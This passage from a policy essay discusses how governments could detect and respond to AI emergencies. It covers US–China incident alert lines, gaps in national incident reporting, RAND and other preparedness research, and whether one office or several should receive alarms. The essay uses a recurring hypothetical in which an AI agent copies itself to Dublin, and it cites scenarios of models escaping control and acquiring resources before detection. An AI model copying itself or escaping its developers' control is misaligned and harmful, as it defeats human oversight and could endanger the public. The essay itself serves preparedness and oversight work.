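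The newest link is between the United States and China. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The leaders' summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but US officials announced plans for an incident line. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

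Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements. It is unclear whether the incident line was working in early December.

Even a staffed line would be of limited use without reports to pass along it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Lee and Hedlin make a similar argument in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* and add that China has no single specialised body like CAISI, since several ministries and agencies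 share the work. If the agent had copied itself to Shanghai instead of Dublin, American officials could not have sent a useful alert until the developer called on Sunday.

Reporting is weak in many other countries too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. It also found clear gaps in cross-border information sharing and joint exercises. The assessment relies on public documents up to 31 August 2026, so it would miss confidential arrangements between intelligence or cyber agencies.

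### Research on preparedness

Researchers were asking who would handle such an emergency well before the incidents of 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined three threats to the United States: a model that escapes control while speeding up AI research, foreign theft of model weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They described a plausible scenario for each threat and asked how the federal government could detect it and respond. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact.

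The proposed remedies include a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, government auditors working inside AI developers, regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. Scenarios are useful for finding gaps, but they can't show how likely or serious those gaps are. These scenarios also rest on disputed assumptions, such as that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development. The worry about whom to contact doesn't depend on those assumptions, and it was still justified in December 2026.

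The RAND report on loss of control, by Somani and colleagues, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the Dublin example, even if officials had learned of the copy on Tuesday night, they would have had no agreed way to decide whether it was an emergency or a matter for the developer. The report also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It came out a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not draw on the public incidents of 2026.

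RAND researchers have also run an exercise four times, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. The exercise can reveal how leaders might disagree, but it doesn't test whether a warning would reach them, because it begins with them already meeting.

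The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues is broader, with 28 scenarios. Besides judging whether each capability could be replaced, the team asked whether it was relevant and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. They then scored how much it would help and its side effects. Twelve of the 13 capabilities they rated would generally need to be prepared in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies a government might choose.

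That ranking looks different when the pilot counts only actions that would change the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. Coordination seems useful nearly everywhere but seldom enough by itself. These figures are as tentative as the pilot's other ratings, which cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they do not measure what any particular government can do. The paper also treats Article 73 of the AI Act as fully in operation, although the high-risk rules were postponed this year.

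None of these methods would show how long a duty officer in London takes to find the right person in Brussels. Governments could measure this cheaply by staging the Dublin example with the real offices and withholding the developer's name for the first three days.

### One lead office or several

A single lead office would help most with the confusion at hour 72. The developer would know whom to call, and one official would be responsible for asking whether an AI model was behind the attack. The think tank CNAS wants CAISI to take this role in the United States and recommends regular exercises with companies and other agencies. Mengesha and colleagues would instead name a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. They cite Chatham House research that found governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 rather than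 beforehand.

The first argument for using several offices is expertise. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a system in which BIS would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to a different lead agency for each type of risk. For instance, the Energy Department might handle nuclear weapons, and CISA might handle cyberattacks on infrastructure. CAISI's predecessor would take any case that didn't clearly belong to another agency, and the most severe cases would go to the president. The Federation estimated that the receiving office would need $8 million a year to deal with 100 to 1,000 reports. When it wrote the plan, President Biden's AI order required some developers to report to BIS. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

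Independence is the stronger reason to keep several offices. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments and reportedly answers to the White House, so if it were the only office to receive a warning, a political decision could suppress it. If several offices received the warning, another might still act. But a case like Dublin is at once a cyberattack, a loss of control and a health emergency, so three lead agencies could each wait for another to act.

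It would be better for each jurisdiction to have one office that receives alarms and several that can act on them. The receiving office would take every alarm, day or night, and have to pass it to a fixed list of other offices within an hour. It should have no power to issue fines, so that developers have less reason to delay reporting. In the United States, CISA seems the best choice, despite its staff losses, because it already works with victims and foreign cyber agencies. CAISI could keep an expert on call to recognise an AI case. In the EU, the AI Office could receive the alarms, but national cyber authorities would need a duty to tell it about attacks that might involve a model. The three receiving offices should also have to alert one another. In the Dublin example, the NCSC knew about the attack almost three days before the developer did, and a prompt alert to CISA and CAISI could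 have led someone to ask the big developers whether any of their agents were missing.
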